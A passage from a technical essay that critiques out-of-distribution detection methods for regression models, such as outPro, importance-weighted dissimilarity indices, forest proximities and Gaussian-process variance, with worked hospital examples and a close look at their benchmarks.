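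Only the final distance distinguishes the two records. If the neighbors' tumors are 8 cm long and the training standard deviation is 2 cm, the correct record is 1.5 standard deviations from them and the faulty one is 51. With a weight of 0.5 on tumor length, the Manhattan distance is about 25 higher for the faulty record, and the product is nearly six times as large.

outPro uses W only to rank the training cases and choose an input's neighbors, so halving every W would change neither the neighbors nor the score. Lu and Ishwaran say that an input with few training cases in its release regions has low values of W and therefore a higher score, but this holds only if the best available neighbors are also far away. Having hardly any near matches does not by itself raise an input's score, so outPro discards some information about how well the training data support that input.

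### Where outcomes enter the calculation

| Step | Uses training outcomes | Uses the new input |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the forest | Yes | No |
| Select and weight the signal variables | Yes | No |
| Find the rules that contain x | No | Yes |
| Count appearances in release regions | No | Yes |
| Choose the neighbors | No | Yes |
| Average the distances | No | Yes |

Outcomes affect the later steps only through the forest's cut points and the variables and weights VarPro chooses, all of which are fixed before any new input arrives. Outcomes can still change a score a lot. If the hospital fitted one forest to survival and another to length of stay, the same patient could get a high score from one and a low score from the other.

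No step in outPro uses the new patient's outcome. Lu and Ishwaran write that outPro can identify departures from the conditional outcome distribution, but like any input-based score, it can do this only if the departures come with unusual values or combinations of the selected variables. The new-drug patient has neither. Refitting the forest to recent outcomes could change the score, but by then the hospital could check the predictions directly against those outcomes.

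In the November manual, Lu and Ishwaran make the more modest claim that the function identifies "observations whose predictor values differ from those in the training data". This describes the calculation accurately.

### The package's new default, and running time

The current default no longer uses the forest to find neighbors. The package added a nearest-neighbor option in August 2026, according to *NEWS*, its list of changes. By version 3.3.0, released in September, the manual by Lu and Ishwaran listed this option as the default. This method computes the weighted Manhattan distance from x to every training case, using only the selected variables, and averages the K smallest distances. The forest-based distances, including the product, remain available.

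This default skips steps 3 to 5 of the published algorithm, so the fitted model affects the score only through the choice of variables and their weights. It also avoids several of the weaknesses described above. It can rank neighbors on a single variable, although automatic selection still adds the others, and one exact match no longer hides a large difference. However, if users supply an ordinary random forest instead of a VarPro model, the package gives equal weight to all of the forest's predictors, and the score becomes ordinary nearest-neighbor distance in the full input space.

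The August update also fixed a mismatch in how thresholds were calculated. The February version scored the training data with a separate function, whose default cut-off for selecting variables was always 0.79. For new inputs, the default cut-off was zero when there were more than 250 predictors. With default settings on such data, the program could therefore compare scores based on one set of variables with a threshold based on another. The manual now advises users to keep all settings the same for both calculations. Users can also set the threshold from a separate sample of typical cases.

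outPro took at most about 12 seconds on each of Lu and Ishwaran's 61 regression datasets and five gene datasets. The largest had only 1,066 cases, so these times are a poor guide to the running time on a hospital's 100,000 records. If implemented literally, the algorithm checks every training case against every release region for each new input. With 150 trees, five signal variables and 5,000 training cases, that is 3.75 million checks per patient. Lu and Ishwaran use faster recursive methods to extract the rules, and *NEWS* recommends the nearest-neighbor option for scoring large numbers of inputs because it avoids building the forest neighborhoods.

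## How else can a detector use what the model has learned?

outPro takes signal variables, weights and, in its published form, a forest's rules from the fitted model. Other detectors take only the weights, or use a forest's terminal nodes, a neural network's internal layers, or the disagreement between several models. None of these scores uses the new case's outcome, so the limits on input-based detection apply to all of them.

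### Importance weights and the area of applicability

outPro's current default, a weighted distance to the nearest training cases, resembles an older method from environmental science. Researchers in that field often fit a model to a few hundred field samples and then predict soil or vegetation across a continent, including climates where nobody took a sample. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into Unknown Space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation splits the training data into groups, called folds, and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others.

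Meyer and Pebesma standardize each variable, multiply it by its importance w_j in the fitted model, and compute a dissimilarity index:

DI(x) = minᵢ √( Σ w_j² (z_j − z_ij)² ) / d̄

Here z_j is the new case's standardized value on variable j, z_ij is the value for training case i, and d̄ is the average weighted distance between two training cases. Suppose the importance is 3 for tumor length, 1 for age and 0 for height. If the new patient differs from the nearest training patient by one standard deviation in both tumor length and age, the weighted distance is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. If the average distance between training patients is 4, the index is 3.2/4, or 0.8. Even a height of 215 cm wouldn't change the index, because height has an importance of 0.

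To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma compute the same index for every training case, but measure distance only to training cases in other folds, just as cross-validation predicts each case without using the rest of its fold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values, and any new case with a higher index is outside the area of applicability.

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated tasks, which combined 81 artificial outcomes across Europe, four sample sizes from 25 to 100 locations, and three random samples of each size. The inputs were 19 climate variables, six of which determined the outcome. The average gap between the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area was 0.002 when the threshold was the 95th percentile. In one task, with 50 training locations and an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area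 and 0.38 outside it. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true absolute error, compared with 0.62 without the importance weights.

The gap of 0.002 looks better than it is because Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile from six candidates for giving the smallest gap on these same tasks. Large gaps in opposite directions can also average out to nearly zero. Meyer and Pebesma point out that their simulated outcomes depend closely on the inputs, so most errors come from missing training data. They expect the index to be less closely related to the error when outcomes are noisier, such as survival after surgery.

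The result also depends on how the data are split into folds. In a simulation with 500 training locations in 50 clusters, random folds gave a cross-validation error of 0.021 and a true error of 0.024 inside the area. When each fold held out whole clusters, the cross-validation error was 0.039 and the true error inside the area was 0.043, but the area was considerably larger. Both cross-validation errors were roughly right for their own areas. A hospital that pools data from several clinics must likewise choose whether to test on new patients from known clinics or on new clinics.

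The index takes only one number per variable from the model, so it ignores the shape of each variable's relationship with the outcome. Replacing tumor length with its logarithm barely affects a random forest, because the trees can make the same splits. But it changes the index, because the gap between 1 and 2 cm becomes as large as the gap between 8 and 16 cm.

### A new threshold and a count of neighbors

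Meyer and Pebesma's 2021 journal version of the method uses a different threshold. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, and Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, both describe it as the 75th percentile of the training values plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

How much this matters depends on the distribution of the training values. If it is normal, only about 0.35% of them exceed the new threshold, compared with 5% for the old one. If it is exponential, with a long right tail, about 4.8% do, so the two thresholds are nearly the same. The new rule therefore doesn't fix the false-alarm rate in advance.

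The source code of the R package CAST, in *Calculate Dissimilarity Index of training data* by Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, also caps the threshold at the largest value among the training cases. Earlier versions of the package used the largest training value that wasn't an outlier. The manual for version 1.1.0, which R-universe built in May 2026, still describes the threshold as the maximum after removing outliers. Mahoney's package standardizes the data separately within each fold, which gives a slightly higher threshold than CAST.

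An index based only on the nearest training case is the same for a patient with one close match as for a patient with forty equally close matches, although the model has much more evidence about the second. As a second change, Schumacher and colleagues therefore count the training cases within the threshold distance and call this count the local data point density. The count is zero outside the area of applicability.

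They tested the count on two simulated maps, each with 100 training locations. For each map, they used cross-validation to fit one curve predicting the error from the count and another predicting it from the dissimilarity index. The count explained 74% of the variation in the true local error when the locations were random and 71% when they were clustered, compared with 57% and 40% for the index. In a real dataset of plant species in South America, the western Amazon had low dissimilarity but also few similar training plots, so the index alone would have made predictions there look better supported than they were.

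CAST optionally reports the count but doesn't use it to draw the area's boundary. The package can also use the index or the count to estimate the error for each new case. But in *The CAST Package for Training and Assessment of Spatial Prediction Models*, Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024) warn that these estimates reflect only how well the training data cover the inputs. Other sources of error, such as a missing variable, need other methods.

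### Terminal nodes and local error

Shaw, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Generalized Proximity Forest*, trace the standard forest similarity measure mentioned earlier to Leo Breiman, who expressed it as a share of the trees and called it proximity:

prox(x, xᵢ) = (number of trees where x and xᵢ share a terminal node) / (number of trees).

If a new patient shares a node with Ann in 100 of 500 trees, their proximity is 0.2. A simple OOD score is one minus the patient's highest proximity to any training case.

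A newer version also accounts for the size of each node. Suppose Ann appears once in the training sample of each of those 100 trees, and each shared node holds five training cases. She supplies a fifth of each of these trees' predictions, so her weight in the forest's prediction is 0.2/5, or 0.04. With weights wᵢ defined this way, the forest's prediction is exactly Σ wᵢyᵢ, a weighted average of the training outcomes.

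Rhodes, Brown and Wilkinson (2025), in *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities*, use these weights to estimate how wrong a prediction might be. They find the training cases with the highest weights and collect their out-of-bag errors. Suppose the forest predicts a hospital stay of six days, and 90% of the errors among similar patients lie between −3 and +5 days. The 90% prediction interval is then 3 to 11 days. (Their printed formula subtracts the lower error instead of adding it, which would put the lower limit at nine days, but their description in words is correct.)

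About 200 neighbors were generally enough for these intervals to contain the true outcome as often as intended. With all the training cases as neighbors, every patient would get an interval of the same width. With fewer, the intervals are wider for kinds of patients the forest has predicted badly before, an adjustment a distance score can't make.

Rhodes and colleagues assume that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way in new cases as in the training cases. If a new treatment cuts typical stays from six days to two, their method still gives an interval of 3 to 11 days. The method is also unreliable outside the range of the training data. It would give the same interval for the two earlier records with tumor lengths of 11 cm and, by mistake, 110 cm. Meyer and Pebesma's index would be much higher for the faulty record.

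### Distance and density in a hidden layer

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in the last layer before the prediction. Li and colleagues describe a common score for classifiers that measures Mahalanobis distance in this layer. With larger values meaning less like the training data, it is

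s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of h(x) over the training cases in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of h(x) within classes. The score is low if the case lies near the center of any class. For a numerical outcome there are no classes, but an analyst can use a single average over all the training cases.

The corresponding density score fits a normal distribution to each class and adds them up:

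p(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training cases in class c. A low density suggests an OOD case. However, a better density estimate need not make a better detector. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrices with the identity matrix, the fit to the training data got worse but detection steadily improved.

These scores depend on the fitted model, but they can also reflect information that has no effect on its prediction. Suppose a network's last layer has two numbers and its prediction is the first one. A case with an extreme second number gets a high score even though that number doesn't affect the prediction. Training tends to fill this layer with information that helps prediction, but the scores are computed without checking this.

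### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process is a regression model that treats the unknown true values at different inputs as jointly normal, with correlations that fall as the inputs move apart. A common choice for the covariance of two such values is

k(x, x′) = τ² exp( −½ Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j² ).

Each variable has its own length scale ℓ_j. A short length scale means that small changes in the variable may affect the outcome. If the analyst estimates the length scales from training outcomes, a noise variable tends to get a very long one, so differences in that variable hardly count.

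The model's uncertainty about the true value at a new input is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x,

where K holds the covariances between training cases, k_x holds those between the new case and each training case, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is the reduction due to the training cases.

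To see how this works, take τ² = σ² = 1 and put all the training cases at a single point:

| Distance from that point, in length scales | v(x) with 1 training case | v(x) with 9 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The variance v(x) reflects both how far away the training cases are and how many there are, while Meyer and Pebesma's index captures only the distance. Schumacher and colleagues compare their count to the variance in kriging, the geographical version of Gaussian-process regression. They note that the kriging variance depends on the sample locations and the assumed correlations but not on the observed values. Once the length scales and variances are fixed, v(x) doesn't depend on the training outcomes either, so a large v(x) shows a lack of data, not a change in P(Y|X).

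### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to fit several models, for example neural networks with different random starting values, and measure how much they disagree. For M models with predictions f_m(x) and average prediction f̄(x), a natural score is their variance:

(1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − f̄(x))².

For classifiers, Li and colleagues give a version based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. With H for entropy and p_m for model m's predicted probabilities, the disagreement is

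H(average of the p_m) − average of H(p_m).

Suppose two models each predict a 50% chance of readmission. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each individual prediction, so the disagreement is zero. If one model predicts 10% and the other 90%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. The score therefore distinguishes patients whose outcomes are hard to predict from patients for whom the models' predictions conflict.

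A random forest is also an ensemble, but its trees don't reliably disagree more on inputs far from the training data, because each tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last split. In Meyer and Pebesma's worked example, the standard deviation across trees had a very different geographical pattern from the true error.

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement can't be the right measure of whether an input is OOD, because it vanishes as training data accumulate while OOD cases still exist. In their test with images of airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as they added training images. But their argument is about the size of the disagreement and doesn't settle how well disagreement ranks cases. In a linear regression with one standardized input z, n training cases and noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line is σ√((1 + z²)/n). With σ = 1 and 100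 training cases, the standard error is 1.0 at z = 10 and 0.14 at z = 1. With 10,000 cases, both values are a tenth as large, so the standard error at z = 10 is still about seven times that at z = 1, and a threshold based on training scores would shrink too.

The problem is more serious for scores that add disagreement to the ordinary unpredictability of outcomes. The highest predicted class probability, which Li and colleagues plotted in their test, is one such score. With 10,000 cases in the regression example, the total standard deviation of a new outcome is 1.005 at z = 10 and 1.000 at z = 1, so a slight difference in noise between two kinds of patients could reverse their ranking.

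### What training leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that a fitted model contains only what helped it predict the training outcomes. Suppose the hospital gave drug A to all 5,000 training patients and recorded the drug in a column. No tree can split on a column with a single value, so the drug has zero importance. The hospital then switches to drug B, and five-year survival for 65-year-olds with 4 cm tumors and two cancerous nodes falls from 60% to 40%. A forest still predicts 60%, and a detector based on its splits or importance weights gives these patients the same scores as before.

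In the earlier example of the new-drug patient, no recorded input showed the change, but here every new patient's record shows it and the detector ignores it. Because the training data contain no outcomes for drug B, these patients lie outside the support of the training data. If the analyst deletes the constant column, the same switch becomes a conditional shift that cannot be detected from the inputs. CAST makes this mistake more likely because its code stops with an error if a training variable has no variance, and the easiest fix is to delete the column.

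The other methods respond to the switch in different ways:

| Method | What it takes from the model | Effect of switching to drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Area of applicability | Importance weights | None |
| Forest proximity | Terminal nodes | None |
| Hidden-layer distance | Internal features | Depends on arbitrary starting weights |
| Gaussian-process variance | Length scales | Depends on a length scale that the data can't determine |
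| Disagreement between networks | Spread of predictions | Depends on arbitrary starting weights |

If the analyst subtracts each column's mean before fitting a neural network, the drug column is zero for every training patient. Training therefore never adjusts the weights on that column, which stay at their random starting values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. Drug B then shifts each network's internal features by an arbitrary amount, so several networks may well disagree about patients on drug B.

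All training patients have the same value in the drug column, so a Gaussian process fits their outcomes equally well with any length scale for that column. For a patient who otherwise matches the nine training cases in the table above, switching to drug B raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.67 if the length scale is 1, but only to 0.11 if it is 10. Both methods can raise an alarm, but only because of a default setting or a random number.

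The same problem arises when a column is nearly constant. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 training patients received drug B, which lowers survival by 20 percentage points, while each centimeter of tumor length lowers it by 5 points. If tumor length has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the inputs are independent, even a model with the correct effects gives tumor length about 25 times the permutation importance of the drug, because the drug hardly varies. A switch from A to B is a move of 10 standard deviations, so in Meyer and Pebesma's distance it counts as much as 0.4 standard deviations of tumor length, or 0.8 cm, even though it affects survival as much as 4 cm would. The model's estimate of the drug's effect would also be unreliable, because with only 50 patients on drug B its standard error is about 7 points.

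### Relevance to prediction and to telling populations apart

Li and colleagues base their objection on image classifiers. The network that barely detected dogs in their earlier test was 95% accurate on the three classes it had learned. They plotted its internal features and found that those for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats.

Larger networks keep more information, but not always enough to separate OOD images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal features of both kinds of image to see how well any detector could separate them. Even with the largest network, the error (one minus the AUROC) stayed above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate the images better using the same features.

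A second problem is that even when the features contain the necessary information, the detector has to find the right directions among hundreds. Li and colleagues show that the right directions depend on the OOD data. They raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by restricting it to the most useful directions, but they needed the OOD images to choose those directions. With one network, using the 32 directions that were best for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at detecting texture photographs and wildlife photographs.

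Linear models show why this happens. Suppose the training and new inputs are both normal with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best linear prediction of the outcome weights the inputs by

Σ⁻¹ Cov(X, Y),

while the best way to tell the two populations apart weights them by

Σ⁻¹ (μ_new − μ_train).

The first expression doesn't involve the new population, and the second doesn't involve the outcome. Suppose two hospitals have patients with the same mix of tumors, but their laboratories measure a blood marker on different scales. Tumor length then predicts survival but not which hospital a patient attends, and the reverse is true of the marker.

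Even with one variable, the best score depends on where the OOD cases are. Li and colleagues consider training values with mean 0 and OOD values with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its distance from the training mean gives an AUROC of about 0.86, and using the value itself as the score raises this to 0.92. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, using the value itself would give an AUROC of 0.08, while distance would still give 0.86.

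Training on examples of OOD cases helps only if later OOD cases resemble them. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class of cups and skyscrapers. It assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but often failed to assign hamsters and mice to it.

### The reply, and a range check on every variable

Lu and Ishwaran could reply that outPro is meant to check whether a prediction is still valid, not which hospital a patient comes from. Li and colleagues partly agree. They write that many users would prefer a model that handles mild covariate shift to one that flags it.

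This is a good reason to ignore the blood marker, but not the drug. The switch to drug B makes the prediction wrong by 20 percentage points, an error that a check on predictive validity should catch. Importance measures how much a variable helped predict outcomes in the training data. A variable that never changed there couldn't help, so its importance of zero isn't evidence that it has no effect.

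The simplest remedy is to add a range check on all variables, including those the model ignores. The analyst stores the lowest and highest training values of each numerical variable and the categories that occurred for each categorical variable. The check flags any new case with a value outside the stored range or set of categories, such as the first patient to receive drug B.

For constant columns, this check costs almost nothing. If a column has the same value in all 5,000 training cases, the chance that this happens and the next case from the same population has a different value is at most 1 in 5,001. Numerical variables cause more false alarms. With n training cases, a new in-distribution case falls outside the range of a continuous variable with probability 2/(n + 1). For independent variables, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

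| Training cases | Variables | In-distribution cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 3.9% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 62 | 475 | Nearly 100% |

The last row matches the size of the breast cancer data described earlier. Gene measurements are correlated, which lowers the figure, but a plain range check would still be of little use. The analyst could instead check only the constant columns and categories, or allow a margin beyond the observed range.

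A range check also flags the 215 cm patient, whose prediction is fine. It misses the patient with a 1 cm tumor and fifteen cancerous nodes, because each value is within its range. The detector should therefore report range alarms separately from its score and name the out-of-range variable. A doctor who reads that no training patient received drug B can judge whether the drug is likely to matter, which the training data can't show.

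## How well do these detectors work for regression?

Lu and Ishwaran tested outPro on a simulation, 61 public regression datasets and five gene-expression datasets, and it ranked at or near the top in most comparisons. But they created every anomaly in these tests by altering inputs along variables they had already found to be predictive. The tests therefore measure how well outPro detects weak support in the signal variables, but not whether it detects conditional shift or avoids false alarms from noise variables.

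### The Friedman simulation

The simulation uses a formula that Jerome Friedman published in 1991, now a common test for regression methods. The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + ε,

where ε is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are ten inputs, so five are signal and five are noise. Lu and Ishwaran generated 100 datasets of 2,000 cases. They ranked the inputs with gradient boosting (a method that grows trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), took the top 10%, and moved them up or down at random by a fixed number of standard deviations. Here the top 10% is a single variable. It is probably X₄ in most datasets, since X₄ accounts for about a third of the variance in Y. A moved case counts as an anomaly only if it lands outside the range from 0 to 1.

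The comparison included six versions of outPro, each using a different distance, and eleven other detectors. The version using the product distance had the best average rank at all five shift sizes, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, and the version using the Manhattan distance always came second. At the smallest shift, nearest-neighbor distance in a neural network's hidden layer and ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked fourth and fifth, ahead of three versions of outPro. At the two largest shifts, a Gaussian process ranked third.

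### Base rates and harmless anomalies

AUC-PR rose with the size of the shift for every method. This is partly because larger shifts create more anomalies, which raises AUC-PR even for a random score.

A variable that is uniform between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289. Adding δ to it takes it above 1 with probability δ, since it must have started in the top δ of the range. Subtracting δ takes it below 0 with the same probability.

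| Shift, in standard deviations | Shift δ | Moved cases outside the range | Largest change in mean outcome beyond the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.014 | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.072 | 7.2% | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 58% | 5.8 |

If the test set contains only moved cases, the third column is also the average AUC-PR of a random score, which rises from 0.014 to 0.58 even though such a score detects nothing. If half of the test cases are unmoved, these values are halved. Comparisons between methods at one shift size are still fair, because all the methods are tested on the same share of anomalies.

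The last column assumes that the moved variable is X₄ and that the formula still holds outside the range. A forest's prediction stays flat outside the range, so the column gives the largest error that leaving the range can add. At the smallest shift that error is 0.14, while ordinary outcomes vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. outPro's lead was clearest at shifts of 0.05 to 0.5, where most of the anomalies would add little error to the prediction.

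A much simpler method would also do very well on these labels. It scores each case by how far its most extreme value lies beyond the range of the training data, and it needs neither a model nor outcomes. With 1,000 training cases, the observed range of each variable stops, on average, only about 0.001 short of 0 and of 1, so this score would rank nearly every anomaly above nearly every ordinary case, even at the smallest shift. Lu and Ishwaran didn't include this method among their baselines.

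### How the copula method makes anomalies

In real data nobody knows the exact support, and the inputs are usually correlated. Lu and Ishwaran therefore make anomalies with a copula, which describes how variables depend on each other, apart from each variable's own distribution.

They convert each value to its percentile u, and then to the value z that has the same percentile in a standard normal distribution. The 50th percentile becomes 0, for example, and the 97.5th becomes 1.96. They estimate the correlation matrix R of these z values and measure how far a case is from the center as √(zᵀR⁻¹z), which is a Mahalanobis distance. To make a new case, they alter z or u and reverse the steps to get back to the original units. They do this in three ways:

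- *Warp* draws a new z from the fitted normal distribution and pushes its percentiles toward 0 or 1, replacing u with u^γ / (u^γ + (1 − u)^γ) for some γ above 1. With γ = 2, a value at the 90th percentile moves to about the 99th. The case counts as an anomaly if its distance from the center exceeds the 95th percentile of the training distances.
- *Joint* takes a training case and moves its z a long way in a random direction. The squared length of the move comes from the top 5% of a chi-squared distribution. The values stay within the observed range, and every case counts as an anomaly.
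- *Support* takes a training case and stretches its z away from the center until its squared distance falls in the top 5% of the same chi-squared distribution. Values can go beyond the observed range, and every case counts as an anomaly.

The joint method makes individual values more extreme, although it is meant to change only the dependence between variables. Moving z a distance r in a random direction adds r²/d to the variance of each of the d altered variables. With ten altered variables, r² averages about 21, so the standard deviation of each rises from 1 to about 1.8. About 27% of the values then fall in the range that originally held the most extreme 5%. A detector can therefore catch many of these cases from single extreme values, without detecting any change in dependence.

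The support method has a more basic problem. It keeps a training case's direction from the center and draws a new distance from the top 5%. In a normal distribution, direction and distance are independent once correlations are taken into account, so this gives exactly the same distribution as selecting the most extreme 5% of ordinary cases. If the copula fits well, then apart from any values pushed beyond the observed range, these "anomalies" are mostly outliers that the training distribution already produces, and they look just like one in twenty ordinary test cases.

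### Results on 61 public datasets

The datasets come from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection, and include real and simulated data. They have 10 to 124 inputs and 47 to 1,066 cases. Lu and Ishwaran trained on 80% of each dataset, created as many synthetic cases as there were test cases, and repeated this 100 times. They again altered only the top 10% of variables as ranked by gradient boosting.

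Ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked first under warp, followed by nearest-neighbor distance in a hidden layer and the Mahalanobis version of outPro. Lu and Ishwaran note that this is expected because Mahalanobis distance also determines the warp labels. Under joint and support, the outPro versions ranked near the top, and the Manhattan distance had the best average rank. Ranks give only the order of the methods, so a method could rank first on most datasets by a margin too small to matter in practice.

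### Results on gene-expression data

The last benchmark uses five cancer studies with 78 to 240 patients each. Lu and Ishwaran kept 475 to 881 genes in each study, chosen for their association with survival. They fitted a random survival forest, a version of the random forest for censored survival times, and used its out-of-bag predictions of mortality as the outcome for regression. This let them include detectors that can't handle censoring.

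The conversion probably makes the task easier for outPro than using real survival times would. The target is the output of a forest, so it lacks much of the randomness of individual survival times and has a structure that another forest can easily learn. The filtering also removed many of the noise variables that a subspace-aware detector is supposed to ignore.

The Mahalanobis version of outPro had the best average rank under warp and support, and the Manhattan version had the best under joint. The lead wasn't uniform, because a Gaussian process fitted to a neural network's hidden features came second under warp. The table gives the rank of each outPro distance among all the detectors, 17 in the first two columns and 16 in the others:

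| Distance | Friedman, shift 0.05 | Public data, warp | Genes, warp | Genes, joint | Genes, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Manhattan | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Euclidean | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Minkowski | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OPTICS | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Lu and Ishwaran conclude that the product works well in low dimensions and that distances such as Manhattan are better in high dimensions. They suggest that when many genes carry signal, multiplying the differences amplifies noise. But the product ranked only tenth under warp on the public datasets, so it isn't reliable in low dimensions either. Manhattan and Euclidean distance look like safer choices because neither ranked below sixth in any column.

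### No changed outcomes, no noise shifts, no errors

None of the three benchmarks changes P(Y|X). In the Friedman simulation, the formula stays the same for moved cases. In the other two, the copula method creates new inputs without outcomes, so we can't tell whether a model would predict those cases badly. Lu and Ishwaran don't report prediction errors for flagged cases in any of the benchmarks.

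The tests also never shift noise variables alone. The main argument for a subspace-aware detector is that it ignores harmless shifts, yet a detector that raised an alarm at every such shift would score just as well in these tests. The tests also always alter predictive variables, which favors a detector that examines only those. Gradient boosting and VarPro are different methods, but both rank variables by how much they help to predict the outcome, so they will often rank the same variables highest.

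Labels based on inputs can be a poor indicator of whether predictions fail. On four of the harmless shifts in *When to Trust a PFN*, including ones in hospital readmission and credit default data, five standard detectors all distinguished shifted cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9. A hospital acting on the alarms would have gained almost nothing because the shifts were harmless, even though such scores are usually considered excellent.

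### How strong were the baselines?

Several of the eleven competing detectors are weak because they began as methods for classification. Maximum softmax probability, for example, treats an input as suspicious if a classifier gives no class a high probability. A regression model has no classes, so Lu and Ishwaran use

1 / (1 + |f(x) − ȳ|),

where f(x) is the prediction and ȳ is the average training outcome. Low values indicate an OOD case. If the average hospital stay is six days, a patient with a common but severe illness and a correct prediction of 20 days gets a score of 0.07 and looks OOD. A patient whose record contains an absurd age, but whose predicted stay is six days, gets the highest possible score of 1. The formula measures whether a prediction is average, which has little to do with whether the input is familiar.

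Two other baselines are similar, so three of the eleven measure nearly the same unhelpful quantity. ODIN, another method from classification, changes each input by 0.01 and then applies the same formula. The conformal baseline measures the distance between the prediction and the median prediction for a set of held-out cases. Conformal prediction normally centers its intervals on f(x) instead, and uses the model's errors on held-out cases to set their width.

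The energy baseline treats large hidden features in a network as a sign that the input is ordinary. Extreme inputs often produce large hidden features, so the baseline may wrongly classify them as ordinary.

The serious competitors are Mahalanobis distance, the Gaussian processes, and the distance and density scores in a hidden layer. A better comparison would add Meyer and Pebesma's importance-weighted distance, which also focuses on predictive variables. Without it, we can't tell from the benchmarks how much outPro gains from its forest-based neighborhoods and how much from focusing on predictive variables.

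### Other comparisons for regression

Several other groups tested detectors for regression in 2025 and 2026. None of the comparisons below included outPro, and their definitions of OOD differ widely.

Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *phepy*, designed three toy problems that make a detector's behavior easy to see. In one, the training cases lie along a line in two dimensions, the outcome depends only on the position along the line, and any case off the line counts as OOD. This is nearly the opposite of the functional definition, because leaving the line doesn't affect the outcome. Mahalanobis distance did well on the line but failed on a wavy circle and on ten-dimensional data with one constant variable. Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute the last failure to the number of dimensions. The constant variable seems a likelier cause, since it makes the covariance matrix impossible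 to invert, and the usual workaround ignores the one direction that matters. Gaussian processes and a neural network that reconstructs its inputs generalized best across the three problems, though the network did so only when its reconstruction errors were measured with Mahalanobis distance.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) splits housing, wine and Friedman data at a threshold on the outcome, Y, and treats one side as OOD. This changes P(Y|X), because the training data contain no outcomes from the OOD side for any input. The paper's detector beat nearest-neighbor distance on all three datasets. However, it could succeed only because cases with high and low outcomes tend to have different inputs. If the inputs didn't help to predict the outcome, no detector could distinguish the two groups.

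In the largest comparison, *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. The OOD cases were materials of a kind missing from the training data, such as carbides or cubic crystals. Across 264 combinations of task, network and type of shift, the best detector had a mean AUROC of 0.531, only slightly better than chance (0.5).

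However, these labels don't reliably mark the materials with higher error. Average error was higher on the OOD materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations. Within those 153, detection improved as the gap in error grew. For the best detector, AUROC rose by about 0.18 with each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to ordinary error, and the ratio explained 45% of the variation in AUROC. Yu and colleagues also tested discarding the predictions with the highest OOD scores. On a scale where 0 is discarding at random and 1 is discarding the worst predictions first, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. They were therefore somewhat useful for finding bad predictions, even though they barely separated OOD materials from ordinary ones.

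To find out why detection failed, Yu and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' hidden features using the correct OOD labels. For refractive index and shear modulus (resistance to changes of shape), these classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.60, so the features contained some information that the detectors missed. For the other three tasks, including bulk modulus (resistance to compression), the classifiers did no better than chance. The difference between shear and bulk modulus is surprising because these elastic properties are closely related, and I'd want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

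Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, judge a detector by prediction errors from the start. They sort test cases into four groups, according to whether the detector flags them and whether the error is large, meaning above the 95th percentile for cases like the training data. A good detector leaves few unflagged cases with large errors and few flagged cases with small ones. Their own score is the estimated joint density of the input and the model's prediction:

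log p(x, f(x)) = log p(x) + log p(f(x) | x).

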